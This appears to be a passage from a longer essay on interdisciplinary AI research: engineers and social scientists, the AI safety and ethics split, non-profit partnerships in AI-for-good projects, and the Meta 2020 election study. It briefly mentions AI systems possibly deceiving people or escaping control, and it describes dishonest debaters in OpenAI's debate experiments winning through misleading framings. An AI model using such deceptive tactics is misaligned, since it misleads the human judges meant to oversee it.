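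A team can study a social topic without asking the questions a social scientist would ask about it. A computer scientist who works on hate speech will probably ask which posts are hateful. A sociologist might ask why such posts increased in one town after a factory closed, or what the targets of those posts do next. Papers on either kind of question would count as societal, so a rise in the number of societal papers doesn't show whether anyone is still asking the sociologist's questions.

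Still, it helps to have engineers study AI's effects on people, because those who build a system can change it, whereas a sociologist who finds a fault has to persuade someone else to. Critics have also complained for years that engineers ignore society, so it would be odd for them to object to this work. A degree in the right subject doesn't guarantee that researchers will ask the right question, as the neurologists on the migraine project showed.

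When a team includes only computer scientists, problem formulation suffers because nobody is trained to ask why hate speech should be a classification problem at all. In the subordination-service mode, the serving discipline at least takes part and can object. Markus and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers wanted "human values" in the technology but paid little attention to the social sciences. They also cite work in which researchers and the public disagreed about which risks matter most.

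The evidence suggests both a gain and a loss, but nobody has measured the loss. Measuring it would require comparing the questions that mixed teams and teams of only computer scientists ask about the same topic. Markus and colleagues compared only how relevant the teams' papers were to topics such as gender and race. They found that mixed teams' papers were more relevant on average, but that computer scientists alone wrote more of the highly relevant papers because they wrote so many papers overall.

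Social scientists are also partly responsible for their distance from AI research. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank summarises an analysis of 60 years of AI publications, which found that companies had overtaken universities as the field's central hubs and that social scientists were less likely to cite AI research from industry. Sociologists who read only university research on AI will be late to learn what companies are building.

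### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who worry about AI's effects on people are also divided, between AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety has roots in writing about threats to human survival and deals mainly with very capable systems, including the possibility that they deceive people or escape human control. AI ethics grew out of the study of harm from systems already in use, such as face recognition that fails on darker skin, and gives more attention to the people harmed. Computer scientists work in both fields, so this division differs from the one between computing and social science.

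Roytburg and Miller (2025) report in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. If people picked partners at random, the figure would be 50% for communities of equal size and 68% if one were four times as large as the other. The separation is therefore greater than chance would produce in either case, although people in any field mostly write with colleagues they already know.

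The communities also compete for attention and money. Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. It noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting teams working on harm from their current products. A company that does both can truthfully report spending more on safety, so choosing what counts as "safety" is also a decision about which work to fund.

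### What the two communities think of studying people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers from across AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked about human research, by which they meant collecting data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments, fieldwork and similar methods. The survey sample had four groups:

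- 32 technical researchers, who train or test models, for example
- 26 sociotechnical researchers, including psychologists and people who study how others use computers
- 25 governance researchers, in law, policy and economics
- 10 normative researchers, mostly in philosophy and ethics

The normative group was too small for most of the statistical comparisons.

Every group said it wanted to do more human research of every type in the survey than it currently did. Sociotechnical researchers did the most human research and also wanted to do the most. Respondents had no clear preference between interviews and quantitative methods, or between experiments and observation, but they preferred field studies to laboratory studies.

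This gap between practice and aspiration is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey measured practice on a scale from "never" to "always" but aspiration on one from "definitely not" to "definitely". Someone who would definitely run a survey when a project called for one, but whose projects seldom do, shows a large gap even though nothing prevents her from running one. Asking the same two questions about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, would have helped, since people may aspire to do more of everything.

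A more informative part of the survey described four risks and asked how useful particular methods would be in dealing with each. For biased decisions by AI tools, for instance, the methods included scoring the AI on datasets about social bias and analysing what had happened to the people it made decisions about. Bo and colleagues calculated how much more useful each respondent found the methods that involved people than the others, on a five-point scale, and fitted a statistical model to the differences.

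Technical researchers favoured human methods less than sociotechnical researchers did, with a coefficient of −0.32 (p = .017). In other words, their preference was about a third of a point smaller, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the two groups really agreed. For governance researchers the coefficient was −0.24, which could well be chance (p = .084). Adding up the model's coefficients gives an estimated preference for human methods in each case:

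| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions by AI tools (high risk, present) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Programmers losing their skills (low risk, present) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Decline of less common languages (low risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers preferred the methods that didn't involve people for only one of the four risks. The kind of risk also mattered about as much as the discipline, which is reasonable because researchers can't interview victims of a harm that hasn't happened yet. It would greatly overstate these results to say that technical researchers don't value studies of people.

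They reported collaborating with other disciplines less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did (p = .001 for each comparison). This may be partly because they need collaborators less. A lawyer who writes about AI has to find someone who understands the models, while a computer scientist who tests a model can often finish the paper alone and so has less reason to compromise on the research question.

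Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among people who had attended a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and through their own networks. About 91% of the respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry, although companies do much of the research. The people who agreed to interviews probably already liked human research, which every member of the research team does. The team argues that the gap between disciplines is larger than they measured, because the strongest sceptics stayed away. They may be right, but they can't establish this from a survey that those sceptics did not answer.

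### Money, time and supervisors

Bo and colleagues asked respondents what had held back their human research. Lack of time rated highest, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. Doubts about whether such studies are robust or useful averaged 1.2. Technical researchers were more unsure about the methods than sociotechnical researchers (1.9 versus 0.87), but the disciplines did not differ significantly on time, funding or access to participants.

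One technical researcher planned a study of how people interact with AI, using methods from neuroscience. It would have cost about $300,000, and the researcher could not run it after losing a major grant. Another interviewee estimated that a computational paper, by contrast, costs less than $1,000.

Each figure comes from one person, and the two are near opposite extremes. A short online survey costs far less than 300,000 dollars, and training a large model costs far more than 1,000. Two other interviewees said their laboratories gave them enough money for human studies. But for a doctoral student choosing between them, a field study surely does cost more than a benchmark. One interviewee's colleague, who ran large studies with people, wanted to go back to benchmarks because a few months' work on them would produce a good result.

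A funder that offered every applicant 20,000 dollars would treat them all the same but rule out most field studies before anyone applied. Bo and colleagues recommend that funders allow for the higher cost of human research and word their calls carefully, since a call that lists only technical topics discourages researchers from writing other proposals. Excluding research in these ways is the kind of nondecision that Bachrach and Baratz described.

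Supervisors can have the same effect on a student. One interviewee's mentors opposed working with human participants. Two others said their institutions or leaders did not see the value of empirical studies. One doctoral student's adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark scores. The student had stopped trying to persuade him, and planned to include the social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as women's work.

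On average, respondents rated damage to their careers as a minor barrier. The average may hide large differences between respondents, because a second-year student can't ignore an adviser's research preferences the way a professor can. It also leaves out anyone who gave up and moved to another field.

### Fair objections and habits

Some researchers avoid human studies for good reasons. Bo and colleagues heard that existing trials of how people work with AI often had poor controls, that some studies used methods that could not answer the research question, and that researchers measured "trust in AI" in doubtful ways. Companies also update models so often that a slow study may describe a product nobody uses any more. People from several disciplines raised these objections, including some who wanted more human research.

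Interviewees also gave reasons that sounded more like habit: a dislike of messy data, the low prestige of empirical work in some groups, and a suspicion that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, is easier to manipulate than numbers. One sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues dismissed a study of ten people as too small. But a small study can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, as the migraine team's fieldwork did.

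One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the critic applies the same standard to technical methods. A questionnaire about trust may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not actually measure trust. Benchmarks have the same problem. A technical researcher in industry told Bo and colleagues that people invent a scale from 0 to 100, declare that it measures goodness and then rank everyone on it. A critic who rejects the questionnaire for this reason but accepts the benchmark is probably acting out of habit.

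Explainable AI shows the risk of putting off research on people. Its developers built methods for showing users why a system had reached its answer, assuming this would help people work with it. Bo and colleagues cite later experiments in which explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions, which nobody could have found by examining the explanations alone.

If more conferences and funders start asking for human studies, researchers may supply bad ones. Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for including people superficially so that research looks valid without the care that would make it valid. For example, a team might finish a safety test, ask twenty online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how safe the chatbot feels, and report an average of 4.2 as evidence from users. The workers would have had no part in deciding what "safe" meant. Bo and colleagues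 offer the term as a warning and do not estimate how common the practice is, but the short, cheerful impact statements suggest that compulsory human studies might also be superficial.

### The 2019 call for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, two researchers at OpenAI, called for more research on people. The paper concerned alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what humans want. One approach is to ask people many questions about what they prefer and train the system on the answers. But people have biases, lack knowledge and get tired, and training in machine learning does not teach researchers how to study these problems.

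Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. Whether it is depends on the judge, because a biased judge may reward whichever system appeals to that bias. AI systems in 2019 were too weak to hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI's part. They wanted psychologists, economists, political scientists and others who knew how to design careful experiments. They did not list sociologists or anthropologists, but they also did not claim that the list was complete.

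The algorithm largely determined the social scientists' question, which was whether people could judge well enough for debate to work. This resembles the subordination-service mode, but the social scientists would have had some power, because a negative result could have ruled out the method.

In its 2019 announcement *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI said it was hiring social scientists to work on AI safety full time. Several of its researchers had also helped organise a workshop at Stanford's centre for the behavioural sciences.

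In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments that an OpenAI team ran in the second half of 2019. The team first planned to show written debates to many online workers and compare the workers' accuracy statistically with two baselines. It dropped this plan partly because it worried that the workers would rush. But even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters did not reliably find the right answer.

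The team then changed its method. It aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and tested new rules mostly on its own members, with puzzles such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited vague wording. Some won by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making only true statements within that breakdown, a tactic also familiar from arguments over problem formulation.

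This was sensible engineering, since a few judges are enough to notice a recurring fault. It also made less use of the statistical and experimental skills that Irving and Askell had wanted from social scientists. Larger experiments came later. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes hiring half of New York University's debating team. Judges who had not read a story answered questions about it more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, though the experiment covered only one kind of task.

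The call created few jobs. Gates, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, guessed in 2022 that there were zero to two openings a year, suited to people who could program and already knew machine learning. One applicant told Gates that the early interviews for such a post covered neural networks and coding but not research with people. Gates had the right training but did not want the work, because imitating AI experiments with human players had little to do with understanding how people think. A discipline can lose influence this way without anyone excluding it, if its members find the only questions on offer dull.

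The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Irving is now chief scientist, later revived the idea with public money. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* takes several of its problems from the 2019 paper. For instance, it invites researchers to test whether people judge AI output better if they have more time or can discuss it first. The agenda is part of the institute's Alignment Project. Bo and colleagues rightly cite the project as an example of funding aimed mainly at technical work, but it also pays for experiments with people.

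The section on human error assumes that each AI output has a quality that someone could in theory know. This assumption suits computer code, which either runs or doesn't, much better than advice on whether to put a parent in a care home, which well-informed people will go on disagreeing about. Lau's *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, a write-up of Irving's October 2025 talk, recommends attracting other disciplines by writing down problems clearly in each discipline's own language. That would probably bring in more people, but whoever writes down a problem has already done most of the work of formulating it.

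Irving and four co-authors have since widened the question. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the human judgements behind alignment "strikingly under-examined" and list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, one of which is that people's values are plural and contested. Political scientists and sociologists know a great deal about such disagreement and may not consider it a bottleneck, since a town divided over its care homes, for example, can decide by vote.

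## Non-profits in AI for social good projects

"AI for social good" is the common name for projects that apply AI to problems such as disease, hunger and climate change. They often pair an AI team from a university or company with a non-profit, an international agency or a government service that works on the problem every day. A small charity that wants software to forecast droughts usually can't build it alone, so if it falls out with the AI team, it is less free to leave than a sociologist who can go back to her own research.

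Non-profit partners are supposed to have a large say in these projects. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021), one AI team wrote that its expertise was only technical and that it worked with partners to define good outcomes. For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people on the partners' side, who had worked on 14 projects for organisations in India, Kenya, Chile and elsewhere. Many had expected their project to produce a tool that somebody would use, but only two of the projects did.

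Some of the 14 were still running, so the count may have risen since. Low numbers are normal in this field, though. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) reports that only one of the twelve papers accepted for a 2021 conference's special theme on language technology and social good mentioned deployment (putting a system into real use).

### What funders fixed in advance

Lin and colleagues found that funders largely determined which problem a project took on, what kind of solution it tried and how long it lasted.

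In one case an international organisation applied to a technology company for a grant that provided three months of help from a student research team. The organisation proposed several problems that AI might solve, limiting itself to ideas that might fit into that time. The company chose a language model for analysing policy documents over the idea the organisation wanted most. People at the organisation hoped to upload documents, press a button and get a spreadsheet. The students built a model and the project led to a publication, but the support then ended and nobody put the model to use.

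The company's reasons are unknown because Lin and colleagues interviewed only the partners. The organisation's preferred project was also an AI project, so the company can't defend its choice as other companies that fund only AI might, by saying that it has little to offer besides engineers. Perhaps the company thought the preferred project would take longer than three months, which would be a better reason, although the company also chose the three-month limit.

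The company had power here even by Robert Dahl's narrow definition. But his method would miss the earlier step, when the organisation left out anything that would take a year or needed something other than AI.

Some funders also had a product in mind. A manager who worked on a platform for sharing humanitarian data described a "perverse incentive of responding to the donor". When someone at a foundation loves the idea of a platform, the team builds it with everything the funder wants to see. The manager said the result may never work in the field because nobody else wants it that way.

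A project to track bees in Indian cities with cameras and image recognition had funding for one year, but the task was too hard to produce a workable model in that time. Short grants like this one suit researchers and students better than their partners, because researchers and students can still publish a paper about an unfinished system.

Like the funders, some of the organisations were keen on AI. Several interviewees said theirs wanted to adopt new technology and catch up with private companies. One project, a chatbot for farmers, began with what an employee called the organisation's "constant reach for what is new out there". It was one of the two projects that were deployed.

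### Three ways into a project

How much say people had depended partly on how they had come to the project. Lin and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

| Group | People | How they joined | What they mainly hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiators | 7 | Started the project for their organisation | A usable product, or experience with new technology |
| Implementers | 4 | Their organisation assigned them to it | Less manual work |
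| Strategists | 5 | An AI team approached them | Lasting contacts, new ideas, credibility with funders |

The people who initiated these projects were often managers or analysts who could influence whether their organisation used AI. They usually chose the problem themselves, but most then had to fit it into someone else's grant or summer programme. Two hired a technology company instead. One wanted to track misinformation and hate speech, compared possible partners, and chose a company because a customer can ask for changes. The company built a platform that government agencies used during elections. The other wanted software to estimate grassland quality, but technical support stopped when the money ran out after a year, and nothing was put into use. Paying the AI team gives an organisation more control over the question, but the organisation must be able to fund the work until it is finished.

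Implementers were mostly field officers and specialists. They carried messages between local people, the AI team and their own managers, and had little say over the problem. One was an ecologist who hoped AI would save her team hours of watching videos of dancing bees. The groups are only rough, since the employee whose organisation lost its preferred idea counts as an implementer despite having helped apply for the grant.

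The strategists had real power because they could say no. But organisations like theirs constantly apply for grants, and a partner from a famous university makes the next application look better. Lin and colleagues concede that the name "strategist" suggests more freedom than these people had.

Both deployed systems came from the initiators' seven projects, and none came from the other seven. That fits the idea that a project does better when the partner brings the problem, but the numbers are very small. If deployment were unrelated to who started a project, both systems would still come from the initiators' projects about 23% of the time.

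### What the organisations put in

The organisations supplied much more than a description of the problem:

- Data. To train the grassland model, staff measured grass in about a thousand places.
- Permission. A project that estimated malnutrition from images of children needed ethical approval from the government, and the partner went through the slow and expensive process of getting it.
- Trust. When a health programme offered mothers information by phone, many didn't want to give their numbers because of earlier scams. Field staff had to go and talk to them.
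- Local knowledge. One specialist told the AI team whether a forest on its map was really a forest.
- Technical checks. A summer team reported accuracy above 90% for a model that ranked environmental complaints. The government manager suspected overfitting, where a model has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.
- Writing and management. Staff ran meetings, helped with papers and wrote funding applications.

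An AI team can do little without the first three of these, so it is odd that the organisations didn't negotiate harder. One reason is probably that the partner hands over data and contacts at the beginning and gets a working tool, if there is one, at the end. By the time the partner learns there won't be a tool, the AI team already has what it needed.

Standing with funders also matters. An organisation working on Indigenous language technology considered naming itself as the leader of a joint grant application, but its chief technology officer hesitated because the university partner had usually won such grants. "It builds into your psyche," the officer told interviewers. Letting the university lead may be the best choice for any single application, but each grant won this way adds to the university's record and gives the organisation even less reason to put itself forward next time.

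### Smaller goals

When projects fell short, the people interviewed often lowered their goals and found value in what remained. The manager of the humanitarian platform had expected a finished product by the time of the interview. It didn't exist yet, but the manager said that things always take longer than you think and that you learn a lot along the way.

A non-profit may be reasonable to accept the project it is offered. An organisation that has never used machine learning can't know in advance what it will get, and three months with some students is a cheap way to find out. But a weak partner that has learned to want what is on offer would also accept. Lukes raised this possibility in his account of power over people's wishes.

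One way to separate the learning from the weakness is to ask whether the gain would still matter if the organisation had no more funders to impress. The manager with the environmental complaints said that the summer project had given the institution a better understanding of the problem, which would be worth having in any case. Someone else valued the publicity because it would help with funding applications, and another enjoyed the "wow effect" that unused models had on the organisation's leaders. These last two benefits are real for an organisation that needs money, but they exist only because the people with money are impressed by AI. In these cases the learning and the weakness are hard to separate.

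Some people still noticed what they had lost. The person from the grassland project welcomed the publicity but called the partnership "insufficient for actually building anything of real substance". Others asked for different arrangements next time. Some of the satisfaction may have been tact, since people who expect to apply for grants with the same university have a reason to speak well of it. Lin and colleagues think some participants praised the AI teams' expertise partly because they felt funding depended on it. The researchers also asked about the original hopes after the event, when people may have remembered them differently. Interviews before the projects started would be better evidence.

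Even if each organisation is right to make the best of a disappointing project, together they may do some harm. If every partner tells a funder that a three-month project was a valuable experience, the funder has no reason to offer a year-long one.

### When the partner is a company

Most people in these interviews had worked with universities. *Towards Equitable Community-Industry Collaborations* (Erete, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reports on design workshops with 18 people from community-based non-profits that had all worked with technology companies. The researchers identified four things that shaped participants' experiences: differences in culture and organisational norms, relations during the project, the feelings involved, and what they call "setting the table". They also traced these experiences to structures of power.

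The two studies broadly agree that power affects non-profits in the daily running of a project as well as through the contract. Erete and colleagues give more weight to norms and feelings, while Lin and colleagues give more weight to grants and goals. Companies, unlike most universities, have something to sell, which can make working with them difficult. A data science manager at a refugee organisation told Lin and colleagues that private partners wanted to sell their software, while the organisation wanted to adapt it. Legal problems also prevented some organisations from buying a product they had intended to use.

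Agreeing on a goal early is not always enough for such partners. Liang, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Participatory Agile Development in Community-Industry Partnerships*, followed one company's project for several years. It began in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and aimed to develop software with and for community health workers. The two sides agreed on their goals but differed over whose expertise came first, how to bring disagreements into the open and how to hold each other to account.

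Liang and colleagues trace these breakdowns partly to Agile development, the software industry's standard method, in which a team builds and revises in short cycles. If a cycle lasts two weeks, a health worker who needs a month to consult her colleagues would miss two cycles.

### "Come to us first"

The people Lin and colleagues interviewed made three main proposals. AI teams should come to them before anyone has settled on an idea and ask what they need. The organisations should share the leadership throughout. Projects should also train the staff who will use the system.

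The manager at the refugee organisation gave a reason for the first proposal that goes beyond good manners. Companies would call and offer to try out their product on refugees, who the manager said were "not guinea pigs". The manager wanted companies to wait until the organisation contacted them.

Co-leadership means that a partner outside the AI team shares the decisions from the choice of problem onward, including whether to use AI at all and, if so, which kind. The election platform ran on a simple linear regression, a statistical method far older than machine learning, because the organisation wanted something that didn't depend on highly trained analysts. An AI team that had to publish in a machine learning journal would have had trouble choosing this method.

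Training has the clearest supporting example. The organisation with the farmers' chatbot insisted that its university partner attend meetings and teach its staff. After the university left, the staff could run the system themselves.

Lin and colleagues point out that both deployed projects had all three features, but they don't say how many of the other twelve did. At least five of the undeployed projects also came from initiators, so choosing the problem was not enough by itself to get a project deployed.

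The study groups its proposals under the term "data co-liberation", from D'Ignazio and Klein's book *Data Feminism*. It means treating community organisations as leaders and designers who share in the money and the decisions, rather than as a source of data or a group to rescue. D'Ignazio is one of the study's authors, and the book's principles supplied its research questions, so the study was more likely to find inequality than, for example, chance problems with the technology. Two projects show what the term means in practice. A project on data about the killing of women turned down large grants in its early stages so that it could build relationships first. Another research team and its community partner applied together for money from outside the academic system, so their project had no official leader and no duty to publish in academic venues.

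A harder problem is that non-profits speak for groups such as refugees or farmers without belonging to them, and Lin and colleagues interviewed none of the people the projects were meant to help. In an interview for another study, a researcher described a trip to discuss AI for wildlife conservation. A senior official loved the idea, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and better guns, because the poachers' guns were newer. If the AI team had gone to the organisation first and shared the leadership with that official, it would have satisfied the first two proposals and still missed what the rangers wanted.

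Shared leadership also takes time that small organisations don't have, so someone has to pay for it. Written partnership codes are meant to settle such matters before the work starts.

### What the AI teams would say

Interviews with one side of a partnership are good evidence of what that side hoped for and how it felt, but poor evidence of why a project failed. The organisation may believe that the researchers lost interest once they had their paper, while the researchers remember waiting for data. Lin and colleagues also found the organisations through websites and reports in English, which probably favours projects that went well enough to advertise. Of the 50 organisations they approached, only 14 replied.

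*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 AI researchers, mostly at universities in richer countries. It cites a McKinsey report that 72% of AI for social impact projects never leave research and development.

Many of the researchers wanted deployment too, and blamed universities' reward systems for holding it back. A doctoral student can spend months on engineering for a charity that won't lead to a paper, while classmates publish three a year. One researcher used to "smuggle" fieldwork into papers about methods and, to satisfy reviewers at computing conferences, spent effort on technical improvements to the charity's project that nobody needed.

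The teams also complained about their partners. One spent about half a year finding out what data its partner had before learning that the partner had never collected what the team needed. Another waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails. Volunteers came and went, so the benefits of training a few of them didn't last. This turnover is a fair objection to the third proposal, which works best where staff stay.

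One researcher built an elaborate interface for a partner organization that wanted more control over the system. The staff no longer needed the interface once they trusted the results, but the researcher thought they would never have deployed the system without it. It is much easier for an AI team to give a partner control over settings than over the research question, and control over settings may be all that some partners want.

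The two studies cover different projects, so they can't settle who was right about any one of them. But both sides said that grants end too soon, and the researchers added that funders don't understand what maintenance costs. This agreement makes the complaint more credible, because people with such different interests rarely invent the same one, though each side might like to blame an absent third party.

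A funder could reasonably defend trying many projects briefly when most fail, provided the ones that work can then get more money. A three-month trial with no follow-up can only end in a paper. The funder could also argue that somebody has to choose between projects because applicants always think their own priority should win. That doesn't explain why the organisation that will use a tool shouldn't choose, once the funder has ruled out what can't be built.

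### Have funders changed their terms?

There isn't much sign that non-profits set the research questions in AI for social good projects. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 23 funders, dating from 2017 to 2025 and covering about $410 million.

The calls offered support for three months to five years, with a median of 18 months. Many encouraged interdisciplinary work, but they seldom expected communities to do more than comment, often once the project had reached implementation. Funders commonly offered technical training and compute, sometimes on their own products. In the Google AI Impact Challenge of 2018, 20 organisations shared $25 million. Google's report on the challenge, *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, says they also received coaching and credit for Google's cloud services.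 None of the 35 documents mentioned training in working with communities. Few included funding for a system after deployment, and one call for climate projects told applicants to find that money themselves.

Some funders did better. Science Foundation Ireland required each core team to include two technical leaders and a "societal impact champion", whose job was to identify and check the problem. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, asked applicants to share the benefits with the people who provide the data. Another call prioritized proposals that sent at least 80% of the money to institutions in low- and middle-income countries.

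Wellcome, a British health charity, comes closest to a case of a funder changing its mind. Its first prize for mental health data, in the UK and South Africa, drew fewer South African applications than Wellcome expected. It asked for feedback, then gave the African Population and Health Research Center the main role in managing the next prize, in Africa. The centre developed the themes and led the selection. Projects got more time, and a person with experience of mental health problems joined the selection panel. Community involvement counted for 10% of the score, so a team could in principle do badly on it and still win.

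Funders may behave better or worse than their calls suggest. Lin and colleagues also analysed the years together, so their study can't show a trend. Other evidence is scattered. Researchers interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues praised programmes that help AI teams and partners define a problem together before they write a proposal, including one from Google in India and several from the US National Science Foundation. They also mentioned the Boring Fund, which supports maintenance. In late 2025 the funder Coefficient Giving commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good*, which examined what stops organisations from launching AI projects in poorer countries and whether to fund the removal of those barriers. Commissioning the report suggests some interest in the question, but it doesn't show that any grants have changed.

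Funders could more easily improve their terms if they knew which projects had worked. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), about a dozen institutions hold most of the $350–600 million a year set aside for AI in development, and apparently none requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Newer funds such as Current AI and Humanity AI don't seem to require it for deployed systems either. Without it, funders learn how a project went mainly from grantees who will soon need another grant.

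## Academics and Meta in the 2020 US election study

A tenured professor can refuse to work with a company more easily than a small charity can. In 2020, seventeen academics used that freedom to negotiate terms with Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) for a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. The terms protected the academics' conclusions well, but protected their choice of questions less.

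Social media is hard to study from outside because people choose whom to follow. If angry people follow angry pages, a researcher who sees only the result can't tell whether the pages made them angry. An experiment can help by changing the feeds of some randomly chosen volunteers and comparing them with the other volunteers a few months later. But only the company that runs the platform can change its feeds. Andrew Guess, a political scientist who became lead author of two of the first papers, had long believed in such experiments and eagerly took the chance to run one with Meta, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

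The project began with Social Science One, an initiative that builds partnerships between companies and academics. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, the initiative's founders recommended Talia Stroud, who studies communication, and Joshua Tucker, who studies politics. Stroud and Tucker then chose fifteen others, and the seventeen worked with Meta's researchers.

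When Facebook announced the project in 2020, it expected between 200,000 and 400,000 US adults to take part. Participants would answer surveys, and some would agree to see a different feed or stop using one of the platforms for a while. Data collection ran from August 2020 to February 2021.

### What the academics secured

Facebook's announcement listed several safeguards:

- Money. Facebook paid its own staff but not the academics.
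- Advance plans. The team wrote down its hypotheses and methods before the studies began and promised to release these plans with the papers, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result.
- Publication. Facebook could review each paper and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject the paper.
- An observer. Facebook invited Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the work and comment on it publicly.

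The contract was public too, unlike the one an AI company later signed with the maker of a mathematics benchmark.

Wagner followed about 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, totaling more than 500 hours. He also conducted 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) questioned him at length about what he had seen. Wagner's is only one person's account, and Meta had invited him, but it is far more detailed than what outsiders usually learn about such partnerships.

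According to Wagner, the academics had the final say over the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. An outside academic was always the lead author. The two sides often disagreed about methods, and Meta's researchers sometimes persuaded the academics. Managers elsewhere in Meta were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication. The academics hired their own public relations firm and refused to meet Meta's.

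These rights are much stronger than those of the doctors, field workers and charities in the earlier cases, but they mostly cover what happens after a study has a question.

### What Meta still decided

Wagner published his verdict in the journal *Science* under the title *Independence by Permission*. He found the research rigorous, carefully checked and ethical. He still did not think it should be a model for other partnerships, because the academics had been independent only as far as Meta allowed. For research on social media to be truly independent, he argued, outside researchers must:

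1. not rely wholly on the company for the study's funding
2. have access to the raw data
3. be able to learn from people inside the company how the platform works
4. be able to guide which work gets done first.

The project failed the first test because Meta paid for the study. The academics took none of the money, so they had no financial interest in the results. They used their institutions' resources for research assistants and publicity. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other places could not afford to do this, which is one reason he did not want others to copy the arrangement.

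It also failed the second test, partly because of how the academics had protected themselves on the first. Outside researchers who want raw data from a social media company often become temporary, paid employees to get access. The seventeen academics refused to be paid, so they did not get that access. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had users' individual data on their own computers. An academic who suspected that a few odd accounts were distorting a result would have had to ask somebody at Meta to look.

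Wagner's evidence on the fourth test, the order of the work, is harder to interpret. The team planned about seventeen papers and could not write them all at once. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed people's feeds, which they told Wagner they expected to show the smallest effects. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes his suspicious interpretation, in which the first big news would be that Facebook does not harm democracy enough to need new regulation.

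The order of the papers can also be explained innocently. The experiments were the quickest to analyse because they didn't require combining several sources of data, and leading journals like experiments because they can establish causes. The academics agreed to the order. But Wagner noted that they could have begun with the paper describing what people saw on Facebook as a whole, whose lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for tenure. Meta didn't have to overrule anyone to get the order it preferred, because it could correctly point out which papers would be ready soonest.

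Meta also set limits that the researchers could not have changed by a vote. Early on, some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they would reduce polarisation or help people recognise false claims, but Meta refused. The experiments could turn off or reorder things Facebook already had, but not add anything. For example, researchers could test what happens when people stop seeing reshared posts, but not what happens when a feed favours posts that both Democrats and Republicans find fair.

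With only a few months before the election, Meta may have had good practical reasons, because new features take engineers' time and can go wrong. Still, Facebook had announced that it would restrict neither the academics' questions nor their conclusions. Wagner's account supports the promise about conclusions better than the one about questions. It also shows why the lack of a veto over findings proves fairly little, since a study that Meta would not have allowed never became a paper that it might have wanted to block. Carl Friedrich's example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes is similar.

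The project covered only the United States. Wagner defended this as keeping the work manageable, since most of the seventeen academics studied American politics and already had too many papers to write. They could instead have run two studies in six countries. Hendrix mentioned that the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen had asked about elections in more fragile democracies, where Facebook had made no comparable effort. Wagner said that choosing scholars already connected with Social Science One was efficient, but that one could also argue Meta had vetted them in advance.

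### The network data

Wagner's third test was whether the academics could learn how the platform works from people inside it. They learned a great deal about how Meta collects, stores and organises data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers were committed scholars who would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

The lead researchers on one of the *Science* papers wanted network data, which record who follows whom, but Meta would not give them these data for individual users. After the journal accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have the network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done network data. "You told us no," the academic said. The Meta researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data.

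Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He saw possible signs of reluctance only in discussions of data access. When the discussion was about method, Meta's researchers readily offered suggestions.

A misunderstanding would have had much the same effect as a refusal, because the academics could choose freely only among the analyses they knew about, while Meta's staff knew the full list. The doctors who worked with AI teams also had difficulty judging what was technically possible. In this study, the academics were in the weaker position even though they were experts in research design, and their difficulty came from being unable to see inside the company rather than from a lack of technical training.

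### What the first papers found

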